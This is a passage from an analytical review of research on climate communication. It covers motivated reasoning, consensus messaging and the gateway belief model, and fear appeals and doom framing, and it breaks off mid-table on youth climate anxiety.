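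This conclusion rests on an imprecise estimate. The 20-point difference between the low-numeracy and high-numeracy gaps has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. The most numerate tenth of the sample was about 110 people, or roughly 14 for each combination of table and political side.

Kahan and his colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that people were 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that crime was more likely to rise, after adjusting for politics and numeracy. They suggest that many participants of all political views already expected a handgun ban to fail. But if an ordinary expectation can change how well people read a table, some of the difference between liberals and conservatives could also come from their expectations rather than from loyalty to their group.

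### Replications

The experiment supports two claims, and later researchers have tested both. The first is that people misread evidence that contradicts their side. The second is that people with high reasoning capacity use it selectively to protect beliefs they value, which is how Persson and colleagues (2021) describe the idea they tested in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. A wider gap among numerate people would support the second claim, but it is harder to detect because researchers have to show that one gap is larger than another.

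Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 746 Western Europeans and a table about immigration policy. Participants' values affected how they read the table, but the most numerate people were not more polarized than the rest. Ballarini and Sloman reported failing to replicate the original effect while testing a way to reduce bias. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, published a guest post disputing whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was close enough to the original to count as a replication.

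Politically motivated reasoning does not seem to be confined to one party. A 2022 study by Guay and Johnston found little evidence that conservatives are more prone to it than liberals, and Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues later re-examined that study.

### The same pattern without motivated reasoning

James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised a more basic objection in 2019. People who trust different sources will react differently to the same evidence, even if they all want only to be accurate. Most studies of climate opinion therefore can't distinguish motivated reasoning from differences in trust.

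Suppose two readers each think there is a 50% chance that humans are the main cause of global warming. Both then hear that climate scientists say it is true. Anna thinks scientists would say so with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Ben also thinks they would say so with probability 0.9 if it were true, but he thinks they would say it with probability 0.8 even if it were false, perhaps because their funding depends on it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives their new beliefs:

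Anna: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

Ben: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

Anna and Ben started with the same estimate and heard the same statement, but their estimates are now 29 percentage points apart. If both hear a second statement and treat it as independent of the first, Anna reaches 95% and Ben 56%. Neither has reasoned badly. Better-informed people may also have firmer opinions about which sources to trust, so the gap could grow with knowledge, as it did in Kahan's survey.

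Kahan's reply uses the same formula. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* (PMRP), he defines politically motivated reasoning as weighing evidence according to whether it supports one's group's position. Ben's 0.8 could be his honest view of scientists, or he could have adopted it because he disliked their conclusion. His answers in a survey might look the same either way.

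*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) reports an experiment designed to separate the two. Thaler asked people factual questions, and for each one they gave a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that might or might not be reliable then told them either that the true answer was higher or that it was lower. By their own estimate, both messages were equally likely to be true, so a person who cared only about accuracy would rate the source the same after either one. People instead rated the source as more reliable when its message suited their politics, on climate change and on several other subjects, including immigration and gun laws.

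This is good evidence that motivated reasoning about climate change exists. It doesn't show how much of the gap between the parties comes from motivated reasoning and how much from differences in trust that people acquired in other ways.

### Does thinking harder divide people?

Kahan's studies compared stronger and weaker reasoners. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, instead changed how much reasoning people could do. They showed American participants six arguments about whether humans are warming the planet, half for and half against, with no mention of parties or policies. Some participants could take as long as they liked. Others had 28 seconds per argument and had to remember a pattern of dots while they read. The researchers also asked participants what they believed about climate change, to separate the effect of those beliefs from the effect of party.

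When people had more time to think, their ratings of the arguments matched their existing beliefs about climate change more closely. Once the researchers accounted for those beliefs, thinking longer did not increase the effect of party. If people use reasoning to defend their party, more time to think should have made Republicans more favorable to arguments against human-caused warming and Democrats less so, even among people with the same beliefs about the climate.

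People's beliefs about climate change are easier to separate from their party than the national debate suggests. In the working paper, Bago and colleagues report correlations between belief and party of only 0.34 and 0.44 in their two studies, and most participants from both parties believed in human-caused climate change.

The experiment also has limits. The 28-second deadline was the average time people needed to read an argument in an earlier test, so many hurried participants may not have finished reading. In one of the two studies, the researchers asked people about their climate beliefs after they had read the arguments, and the arguments may have changed their answers. Many people may also have taken their climate beliefs from their party. A Republican who became a skeptic in 2009 because Republican leaders were skeptical would count in this analysis as reasoning from prior belief.

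Bago and colleagues accept that either a motivated or a rational account could explain why people rely on prior beliefs. But their results make it harder to argue that reflection itself makes people return to their party's position.

### Corrections rarely backfire

If people defended their identities strongly enough, correcting a false belief might make them hold it more firmly, which researchers call a backfire effect. This would alarm science communicators, because saying nothing would then be better than correcting the belief.

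In a series of experiments, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter corrected dozens of political claims, many on divisive subjects, to see whether the corrections would backfire, and found that they rarely did. People generally moved toward the facts, even when the facts were unfavorable to their own side. The newspaper experiment with climate skeptics and the 63-country tournament had mostly similar results.

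Merkley and Stecula found a backlash among Republicans, and so did Zhou. It came from endorsements and appeals rather than factual corrections, so it doesn't contradict Wood and Porter. It suggests communicators should worry less about stating facts to skeptics and more about which politicians appear alongside them.

Identity-protective reasoning can occur without backfire. People can protect a belief by giving contrary evidence too little weight, in which case they would still move toward the facts, but more slowly than they should. But because backfire is rare, we can rule out the most pessimistic version of the theory, in which facts are useless or harmful once an issue has become partisan.

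### What communicators should do

If Kahan is right, a clearer explanation of the evidence will not close the gap, because skeptics have a good personal reason to resist it. Communicators should instead make it possible for people to accept the science without seeming to betray their group. In the 2012 article, Kahan and colleagues recommend using communicators from different cultural backgrounds and presenting policies in ways that appeal to different values. But in a Yale news release, *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012), Kahan said that more information could help if it did more than communicate the evidence.

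Prevention matters even more on this account. Kahan and his colleagues point out that very few factual questions become signs of group membership. Americans are not polarized over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for instance. On questions like that, people of all backgrounds successfully rely on others to tell them what experts know. The best time to protect an issue from party politics is therefore before politicians attach themselves to it, and by 2012 that time had long passed for climate change.

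If distrust is the main problem, communicators need to change Ben's 0.8. Telling him again that scientists agree will persuade him only a little. It would help more to give him reasons to think that scientists would speak up if the claim were false, such as cases in which they abandoned a popular theory or in which people who wanted to prove them wrong checked their data. This takes time, but no one has to work around his identity. Bago and colleagues conclude that accurate information about climate change may be effective in the long run.

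Both accounts recommend some of the same messengers. Kahan could say that the Republican speakers in Benegal and Scruggs's experiment were persuasive because they made it safe for other Republicans to agree. But Ben might reason that a Republican politician, who could lose his seat for endorsing climate science, would endorse it with probability 0.5 if it were true and only 0.05 if it were false. The endorsement would then raise Ben's confidence in climate science from 50% to 91%. A successful campaign with Republican messengers therefore wouldn't show which account is right.

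Under either account, part of the deficit model holds. Information does change beliefs, usually by a little and usually in the right direction. In the 2012 survey, people with higher science and numeracy scores were also less worried about nuclear power. The coefficients imply that this pattern held in both value groups, although the gap between them widened there as well. But the idea that Americans disagree about climate change because one side knows less science fails, since hierarchical individualists in Kahan's sample scored slightly higher than egalitarian communitarians on both tests.

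## The 97 percent message: telling people that scientists agree

Consensus messaging tells people what share of the relevant experts agree on a claim. Messages about climate change nearly always give the share as 97%, and they are among the most tested in the field. A skeptic has to concede less to accept such a message than to accept an argument about the atmosphere. A Republican, for example, can agree that most scientists believe in human-caused warming without believing in it himself. Supporters of the message hope that he will then start to wonder why scientists believe it. Kahan doubts this, because his experiments on cultural cognition suggest that people judge who is an expert by whether that person's conclusions match their own views.

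### What the figure counts

The best-known source of the figure is *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), by John Cook and colleagues. They collected the abstracts of 11,944 papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and rated whether each one endorsed the view that humans are causing warming. They found that 32.6% endorsed it, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% called the cause uncertain and 66.4% took no position. When they excluded the abstracts that took no position, 97.1% of the rest endorsed the view.

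A paper on how corals respond to warm water has no need to say what warmed it, so it would be wrong to conclude that only a third of climate papers support the consensus. Cook and colleagues also asked scientists to rate their own papers in full. Far fewer of those papers took no position, about 36%, and again 97% of the rest endorsed the consensus.

This is a count of papers, though, and the usual message is about scientists. A scientist who wrote ten papers could count ten times. Surveys of scientists give similar results (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015, *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*), so the loose wording probably doesn't mislead anyone much. The count also covers only the cause of warming, not how dangerous warming is or what governments should do.

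Most people underestimate how much climate scientists agree. Americans in the 2015 study put agreement at 67% on average, and in a 2014 survey it cites, only 12% of Americans put it at 90% or higher. Participants in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov and colleagues, 2024) came much closer, guessing 85% on average, with country averages from 76% in China to just under 90% in Germany. But the researchers recruited mostly through social media and mailing lists, and two thirds of the participants had degrees. The British participants guessed 89% on average, compared with 65% in a separate British survey cited in the paper.

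A consensus message can raise people's estimates of expert agreement only if experts agree more than people think. Anyone planning such a message about AI would first need to know how much experts agree and how much people think they do.

### The gateway belief model

The gateway belief model explains how a fact about scientists could end up changing support for climate policy. It has four links:

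1. The message raises a person's estimate of how many climate scientists agree.
2. The higher estimate strengthens the belief that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and also makes the person more worried.
3. The stronger beliefs add to the worry.
4. Belief and worry together increase support for action.

In the original version of the model, people's estimate of scientific agreement affects their support for action only through their belief in climate change and their worry about it. The effect shrinks at each step, so the model predicts that telling people scientists agree will have a large effect on their estimate and a small one on their support.

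The 2015 study tested this on 1,104 Americans. Ten groups saw versions of the 97% message, such as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor, while a control group read entertainment news. Everyone answered the same questions before and after, on scales from 0 to 100. The message raised participants' estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points compared with the control group. In the statistical model, each extra point in that estimate was associated with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it and 0.07 points more worry. Each extra point of worry was associated with 0.19 points more support for action, and each extra point of either belief with 0.08 points more support.

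Multiplying the coefficients along each route from the message to support, then adding the products, gives about half a point on the 100-point scale. So even if every link in the model is right, a single message raises support very little.

### What the larger experiments found

*The gateway belief model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) repeated the test with 6,301 Americans, half of whom saw the message. This time all five outcomes rose significantly, including support for action. Much of the difference between the published effects and the smaller ones from the 27 countries arises because the researchers calculated *d* by dividing each gain by the spread of the changes in people's answers. People mostly give the same answer when asked a question twice within a few minutes, so that spread is small and *d* is large. The fourth column of the table gives *d* with the same gains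 divided by the spread of the answers themselves.

| Outcome | Gain over control group, U.S. | Published *d*, U.S. | *d* from spread of answers, U.S. | *d*, 27 countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate of agreement (0 to 100) | 16.2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Climate change is happening (1 to 7) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Humans cause it (1 to 7) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry (1 to 7) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
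| Support for action (1 to 7) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Calculated this way, the two studies nearly agree on everything except the estimate of agreement, where the 27-country participants had less to learn.

Većkalov and colleagues ran their test in the summer of 2023 with 10,527 people. The control group also read a consensus message, that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day, so that everyone had just seen the number 97. The climate message still corrected estimates of agreement in every country. Its effect on worry was small, with a confidence interval that includes zero (−0.01 to 0.10). The evidence leaned weakly against any direct effect on support for public action, and the interval of −0.03 to 0.08 suggests that any effect there is tiny. That range includes the American result, so the two studies don't contradict each other on policy support.

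The large effect on estimates of agreement is also somewhat suspect. Participants estimated the percentage of scientists who agree, read that it was 97%, and estimated it again a few minutes later. In the 2015 data, nearly a third of those who saw the message then answered exactly 97. Some had surely changed their view of what scientists think, but others may only have remembered the number.

In China, *The Gateway Belief Model* (2025) reports a preregistered replication with a national quota sample of 1,506 people. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement, both of the measured beliefs about global warming, and support for public action. But the data only partly supported the model's chain of links. Changes in the estimate of agreement directly predicted changes in support for government policies and in what people intended to do themselves.

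The American replication had a similar problem. The indirect link between people's estimates of scientific agreement and their support, through belief and worry, had a standardized coefficient of 0.04, while the direct link had one of 0.06. The estimates may still matter, but they don't seem to work only through belief and worry.

### Adding a crisis

Repeating that humans are warming the planet may be a waste if people already accept it. Većkalov and colleagues therefore gave a third group the usual message and added that 88% of climate scientists agree climate change is a crisis. The figure comes from a survey of authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

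Compared with the plain message, the extra sentence did not increase belief in a crisis, worry or support for action, and the evidence for no added effect was moderate to strong on all three. Participants had already guessed that 84% of scientists would call climate change a crisis, so they had little to correct, and German participants had guessed slightly too high. People who read the 88% figure also learn that about one scientist in eight doesn't agree. Earlier studies found that even a little visible dissent can weaken a consensus message.

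### Who changes their estimate

The message corrected estimates of scientific agreement most among the groups that communicators worry about. In both American experiments, it raised estimates more among people on the right than among those on the left. Across the 27 countries, the effect was larger among right-leaning participants and among those who distrust climate scientists.

This is mostly because they started lower. In the American replication, conservatives started at 62% and liberals at 76%. Većkalov and colleagues note that if a left-leaning and a right-leaning person both start at 75%, the left-leaning person will probably move more. So distrust still reduces how far the message moves people, but for whole groups, conservatives' lower starting point outweighs it.

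Correcting an estimate of what scientists think is also a smaller concession than changing one's own mind. In the American replication, conservatives' own beliefs, worry and support did not reliably rise more than liberals'. The message brought the two groups closer on what scientists believe but hardly changed the gap in their own beliefs.

The message has sometimes backfired. Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) found that it did so among Americans with strong free-market views, and Bolsen and Druckman found the same among politically sophisticated Republicans. But a later American experiment by Cook and colleagues found that the message weakened the influence of free-market views on belief in climate change, and recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that its effect did not depend on ideology. Communicators therefore have little reason to fear that the message will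 make skeptics more skeptical.

### The dispute over the links

In *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, Kahan (2017) reanalyzed the data from the 2015 experiment and argued that they did not support its conclusions. The published before-and-after averages for belief, worry and support combined the people who saw the message with the control group, which hid the message's effect. When he separated them, support for action had risen 2.1 points more in the message groups than in the control group, and belief that climate change is happening had risen 2.5 points more. Neither difference was statistically significant. The message did affect worry and the answers about human causation, but it explained less than 1% of the variation in either.

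The question on human causation had another weakness, which the replication kept. It asked people to assume that climate change is happening and then say how much of it humans cause. Someone who thinks the planet isn't warming could therefore change their answer without changing their beliefs.

Kahan also objected to the statistical model. It linked the message directly only to people's estimates of scientific agreement. The model estimated the later links from everyone's answers together, including those of people who had read about a Star Wars cartoon instead of the message. Those coefficients show that people who raised one answer tended to raise another. Kahan called them correlations, but the experiment was supposed to provide stronger evidence than that.

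Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (2017) that they had originally included direct links from the message to every outcome, but removed them because the message had no significant effect of its own once the model included the estimate of agreement. They also argued that a message can have an indirect effect even when its total effect is too small for an experiment to detect, and pointed to their new replication, in which every outcome changed.

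Kahan was right that the 2015 experiment did not provide good evidence that the message raises support for action. It had eleven groups, so only about 100 people can have been in the control group, far too few to detect effects this small. The replication then showed that the message does raise support, at least for a few minutes. Kahan had already complained that a huge sample can make a trivial effect statistically significant. That is a fair point about whether the effect matters, but his first objection was that the evidence for it was missing.

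Van der Linden and colleagues write that an effect of 0.15 matters because it is like moving public support from 50% to 54%, and that smaller shifts have decided elections. But their published effect on support for action was 0.09, and it came from a question about whether people should do more or less to reduce climate change, which didn't require anyone to accept a tax.

### Why random assignment doesn't settle it

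The replication could not settle the argument over the later links because researchers can randomize who sees the message but not whose estimate of agreement rises. Suppose the message raises that estimate by 0.47 standard deviations, as it did in the 27 countries. Suppose also that each standard deviation of the estimate goes with 0.2 standard deviations of belief, and each standard deviation of belief with 0.1 standard deviations of support. The last two numbers are illustrative, but they are close to some of the coefficients in the American replication.

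Effect on belief: 0.47 × 0.2 = 0.094

Effect on support: 0.094 × 0.1 = 0.0094

Only the 0.47 comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. The 0.2 could be too high because participants who read carefully, or who want to please the researchers, may both give a higher estimate of agreement and report more belief. The link between belief and support could be too high for the same reason. If half of each of these two links comes from such shared causes, the real effect on support is 0.47 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.0024, a quarter of the first result.

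Measuring changes in each person's answers partly solves this problem, since a person who is always worried will be worried both times, but it doesn't remove other influences on how answers change during the survey. In the American replication, worry rose by 0.28 points among people who saw the message and by 0.18 among those who did a word-sorting task instead, so nearly two thirds of the first group's rise was not due to the message.

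Researchers can't easily check the estimated effect of 0.0094 by measuring support directly, because an experiment would need more than 350,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

The message might also change belief without changing anyone's estimate of agreement. The sentence "97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening" contains the climate claim itself, and a reader may find that claim more believable after seeing it again. A communicator who only wants to know whether to use the message can ignore how it works and look at the total effect. But if the estimate is the gateway, anything that raises or lowers it should move belief in the same direction. Van der Linden and colleagues accept that showing the later links are causal would take separate experiments that change belief or worry directly.

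### What people conclude about the scientists

A person who hears that 97% of scientists agree also learns something about the scientists, who may all be good at their jobs or may all be saying what is expected of them. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) asked 847 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed. At each level, participants rated how likely it was that humans are causing climate change, how skilled the scientists were at finding the truth, and how biased they were, meaning how much they tended to take a position whatever the evidence.

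Belief in human-caused climate change rose by 0.24 points for each additional point of agreement among scientists, or about 12 points between the lowest and highest levels. As agreement rose, people saw the scientists who supported the consensus as more skilled but also more biased. These perceptions are compatible because one would expect near-unanimity from a very competent field and also from a very conformist one.

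Changes in how people saw the scientists accounted for 45% of the total effect on belief. In two further samples, the share was 40% and 9%, with perceived skill the most important part each time. These shares vary too much to support a precise estimate. They also come from the same kind of analysis that Kahan criticized, because the researchers did not randomly assign participants' opinions of scientists.

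Responses also varied a good deal around the average. For about a quarter of participants, belief fell overall as agreement rose. Raising agreement from 97% to 99% lowered belief for 54% of them, though some of that is probably noise, because people rarely put a slider in the same place twice. These reversals were more common among people whose opinion of the scientists' skill had also dropped. Age, education and party did not clearly predict them.

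Orchinik and colleagues then tried to change people's opinions of scientists directly. They randomly assigned about 1,700 other participants to read one of two short texts before answering the same questions. One described the long history and foundations of climate science. It raised belief in human-caused climate change by 2.4 points out of 100, beyond the effect of the agreement level, and raised the perceived skill of scientists who support the consensus by about as much. The other text explained how scientific institutions limit bias, and its effect on belief was much less certain.

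The second text is close to what was needed for Ben, the imagined reader who thought scientists would endorse human-caused warming even if it were false. But neither text did much to change people's views of how biased scientists are. It may be easier to persuade people that scientists are competent than that they are honest. One paragraph is also a weak test, and participants answered questions about five imaginary levels of agreement in a row, whereas a real campaign gives people one figure.

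### Lowering the estimate

Opponents of climate policy understood the influence of perceived scientific agreement before psychologists tested it. In 2002 the Republican strategist Frank Luntz warned that the public's views would change if people came to believe the science was settled, and he advised keeping scientific uncertainty at the center of the debate.

Experiments have also lowered people's estimates of how much scientists agree. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (Kerr and Wilson, 2018) cites studies that did this with texts from skeptic organizations, news reports that gave skeptics disproportionate space, and a video alleging a climate conspiracy.

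*The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025) uses data from two such experiments, with 207 and 755 Americans, to test the gateway model in reverse. Misinformation lowered estimates of scientific agreement, and lower estimates were associated with weaker beliefs and less support for action. The indirect effect on support appeared only in the larger experiment, and the pattern of direct effects did not exactly match the original model. As before, researchers had randomly assigned only the first step. Still, the results are useful evidence that estimates of agreement can fall as well as rise, which a campaign with opponents has to expect.

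### How long the effect lasts

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes. According to Većkalov and colleagues, other studies still found the effect on estimates of agreement days or weeks later. The longest follow-up here is by Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016). Their consensus message initially raised Americans' estimates of the probability that humans are causing climate change, but not their support for climate policies. Six months later, the estimates no longer differed significantly from those before the message.

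Kahan has long argued that this message has already been tested in the real world, since campaigns have publicized the consensus for years without much visible result. His opponents answer that the campaigns reached too few people and that misinformation spread at the same time. Americans may have become more aware of the consensus since then. In Orchinik and colleagues' sample, the average estimate of agreement was 78%, compared with 67% in both of the earlier American experiments, although differences between the samples could explain some of the increase. Only 12% put agreement at 95% or more.

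Repeating the message should gradually stop working on people who already know the figure, but it may still help people who hear it contradicted. Većkalov and colleagues cite evidence that a second exposure helped participants who had encountered conflicting claims since the first.

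## Messages of climate catastrophe: do they mobilize or paralyze?

Telling people that scientists agree about the cause of warming leaves out how bad warming could get. In July 2017 the journalist David Wallace-Wells described the worst possibilities in "The Uninhabitable Earth," a New York magazine cover story. He wrote about lethal heat, food shortages, plagues, war and economic collapse, and told readers that however much they knew, they were "surely not alarmed enough." The article is an example of doom framing, which presents a risk as catastrophic and near, with little or no emphasis on what can be done. It became the most-read story in the magazine's history, according to Sierra Club's *Fear Factor*, which defends the article as a thought experiment.

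Futurism's *Alarmism Will Not Help Us in the Fight Against Climate Change* quotes a passage in which Wallace-Wells called it unlikely that all his scenarios would come true in full. Although he also called them "our schedule," he expected the devastation along the way to shake people out of their complacency.

The climate scientist Michael Mann objected almost at once. He thought Wallace-Wells had exaggerated how soon frozen methane could escape and speed up warming, and had misread a study of satellite data. The study had corrected a temperature dataset that showed too little warming, bringing it into line with the others. Mann wrote that the evidence was bad enough without exaggeration, particularly exaggeration that "feeds a paralyzing narrative of doom and hopelessness" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2017).

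In Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on "The Uninhabitable Earth" gets wrong* (2017), most of the scientists who reviewed the article also thought it went beyond the evidence. Richard Betts of Britain's Met Office called it hyperbole to suggest that the Earth would become uninhabitable on anything like that timescale. Daniel Swain of the University of California thought Wallace-Wells had described some dire consequences accurately but had not conveyed how likely they were. David Archer of the University of Chicago found errors but did not think the overall thrust was wrong. Within a week the magazine published an annotated version with sources and several edits based on scientists' comments.

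Worst cases are worth writing about because, as another reviewer, Victor Venema, pointed out, unlikely scenarios can make up a large part of the total risk. Suppose there is a 95% chance of damage worth 10 and a 5% chance of damage worth 100. The expected damage is 9.5 + 5 = 14.5, so the unlikely scenario accounts for about a third of it. Leaving that scenario out misleads readers, but they also need to know its probability, which Swain found missing.

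Wallace-Wells has argued that the public should know about even a one percent chance of human extinction. Guenther (2017), in *A Defense of Climate Tragedy*, explained that he wanted to frighten people into demanding immediate action, and she criticized scientists for attacking him instead of welcoming him as an ally. Wallace-Wells and Mann discussed their disagreement that November at NYU's event *The 'Doomed Earth' Controversy* (2017).

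Pierre Friedlingstein, one of the harsher reviewers, feared that an article so easy to disprove would help people dismiss climate change altogether. The commentator Oren Cass soon used it in a similar way. According to Physics Today, Cass called the article disconnected from reality and cited Mann's criticism. He also cited a survey in which 39% of Americans thought global warming had at least a 50% chance of making humans extinct, while 30% thought warming was mostly natural. If the survey is accurate, a large minority of Americans were already more alarmed than the science justified, and complacency was not keeping them from acting.

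Science Feedback's reviewers assessed only accuracy, which does not by itself determine whether a warning leaves readers hopeless or moves them to protest. Mann and Wallace-Wells were both predicting how readers would react, and psychologists had been testing similar predictions for decades.

### From threat to action or avoidance

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat to the audience. Researchers suspected early on that such messages could fail. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified three defensive reactions in 1953. People may stop paying attention, turn against the person frightening them, or avoid the message by forgetting it or playing down the threat.

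Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, is meant to explain when people defend themselves like this and when they act. Suppose a woman reads that rising seas will flood her town. She first judges the threat by how serious a flood would be (severity) and how likely it is to reach her house (susceptibility). If she thinks a flood would be minor or would only affect people by the harbor, she has no reason to be afraid, and the process ends there.

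If the threat does frighten her, she judges efficacy, which is whether a response would work and whether she could carry it out. She may doubt that raising the house would keep the water out (response efficacy), or she may believe it would but think she can't afford it (self-efficacy).

Her response depends on that second judgment. If she thinks she can protect herself, she turns to danger control and raises the house. If not, she is still afraid, so she tries to reduce the fear instead. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes this as fear control. She might decide that the scientists are exaggerating, or stop reading about floods.

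Under this model, Wallace-Wells and Mann could both be right about different people. Wallace-Wells thought most people never got past the first judgment because they didn't grasp how severe the threat was. Mann feared that people who did grasp it would fail at the second. In the model, a more frightening article helps readers who already know what to do and harms readers who feel helpless.

### What health campaigns can and cannot show

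Most tests of fear appeals concern health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review, is a meta-analysis of 248 independent samples totaling 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals improved a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behavior by *d* = 0.29, which would move the average person from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 61st.

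The results support part of Witte's model. Fear appeals worked better when they included a statement that the recommended action was effective or that people could carry it out. But appeals without such a statement did not backfire, although a strong version of the model predicts that they would. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, and no support for the old idea that very frightening messages work less well than moderately frightening ones.

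These findings count against a general rule that fear paralyzes people. They don't fully test the model, however, because leaving efficacy out of a message is different from convincing people that nothing will work. Smokers, for example, already know that quitting lowers their risk. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear directly, so most could not show whether people were controlling danger or fear.

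According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, some researchers still think that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. Earlier meta-analyses found positive, null and even negative effects. One difficulty is that researchers often measure what people think or intend instead of what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study in the review measured behavior, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

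Even a reliable result from health research may not apply to climate change, mainly because response efficacy differs. A smoker who quits lowers her own risk of lung cancer even if nobody else quits, whereas a driver who gives up her car will live in practically the same climate as before. The driver can reasonably believe that emissions cuts work and that she is able to make them, and still conclude that her own cuts won't protect her. She needs to believe that enough other people will act, which a health campaign rarely has to establish.

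Acting on a climate warning is also harder than acting on a health warning. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better for things people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than for things they must keep doing. Cutting emissions takes decades. It also depends on policies that the parties fight over, so a frightened Republican may have to support something he associates with Democrats, which he wouldn't have to do to get screened for cancer.

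### Frightening people about the climate

In "Fear Won't Do It" (2009), one of the best-known climate studies on Mann's side of the argument, Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole drew on two studies of how people in Britain responded to images of climate change. They found that frightening images attracted attention but were generally poor at engaging people personally. Images connected to everyday life and concerns engaged people more. The research helps explain how people experience such images, but how engaged they feel while looking at one is weak evidence of what they will do later.

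In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed a reason other than helplessness for people to resist dire warnings. Many people believe that the world is basically fair. A catastrophe that will hurt children who did nothing to cause it threatens that belief, and they can protect it by denying the catastrophe.

*Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes Feinberg and Willer's first experiment. The researchers measured how strongly 97 Berkeley undergraduates believed in a just world and how skeptical they were about global warming. The students then read an article about warming that ended either in disaster or with possible solutions. Skepticism rose after the dire ending, particularly among students with a strong belief in a just world, and fell after the hopeful one. But the endings differed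 both in how threatening they were and in how solvable they made the problem seem, so the experiment can't show which difference changed the students' skepticism.

Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* also describes a second experiment, with 45 online participants. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half unscrambled sentences with the opposite meaning. This was meant to briefly strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world. All of them then watched alarming videos about climate change, and those who had unscrambled the just-world sentences were more skeptical afterwards. The result supports the proposed mechanism, but the experiment didn't compare dire messages with milder ones, because everyone saw the same kind.

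Both experiments were also very small. The second had 22 or 23 people in each group, so it had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about *d* = 0.85 or larger. Messages about climate change almost never have effects that large. When a study this small finds a significant effect, it probably overestimates the effect's size.

The 63-country tournament tested gloomy facts about the consequences of climate change on a much larger scale, with nearly 5,000 people in each group. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that average belief in climate change didn't fall, though it should have if dire messages usually made people deny the problem. Average support for climate policy didn't fall noticeably either.

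The gloomy facts increased willingness to share more than any other intervention, and they did so even among people who mostly did not believe in climate change. Participants agreed to post a tip that eating no meat or dairy at two out of three meals a day could cut food-related emissions by 60%. Their greater willingness to spread practical advice is some evidence against paralysis, but it was only an intention, and posting takes a few seconds.

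Tree planting took more effort, and the gloomy facts reduced it. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people who had just read about an enormous problem may have thought planting a few trees was futile. That would fit Witte's model, but an appeal to work together, which wasn't gloomy, also reduced planting. Impatience after a long intervention is an equally good explanation, though when the researchers adjusted for time, the gloomy facts were not among the interventions that increased planting.

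The gloomy facts also seemed to reduce policy support among people whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 on the 100-point scale. This is the tournament's closest result to the backlash that Feinberg and Willer found. But the researchers estimated initial belief with a statistical model, because most participants rated their belief only after the intervention. Average belief was about 86, so the result also depends on a fairly small part of the sample. Still, the result fits the larger drop in support among conservatives that Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues found in the same data.

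Another intervention in the tournament, closer to a message of hope, gave people reasons to think that collective action works. It raised policy support among people with moderate to high belief in climate change, and it raised belief among skeptics. Vlasceanu and colleagues named four interventions that reduced tree planting, including the gloomy facts but not this one.

Nobody in the tournament saw the gloomy facts together with the case for collective action, the combination Witte's model recommends. The experiment that told participants 88% of scientists call climate change a crisis added only alarm, which had no extra effect. The warning in *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis* that stressed readers' ability to act comes closer to that combination, but its benefit was clear only among Democrats.

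Giving people something personal to work on may not be enough. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) reports another tournament, in which feedback on people's carbon footprints did not change their behavior. People can learn from this feedback how much they contribute to the problem, but it gives them little reason to think that reducing their footprint would help.

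### Climate anxiety among the young

Many critics of doom framing point to young people who seem to have lost hope. They usually cite *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 1,000 people aged 16 to 25 in each of ten countries. Overall, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it negatively affected their daily lives. The table gives the share who agreed with some of the other items in three of the countries.

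| | All ten countries | United States | Finland | India |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The future is frightening | 75% | 68% | 56% | 80% |
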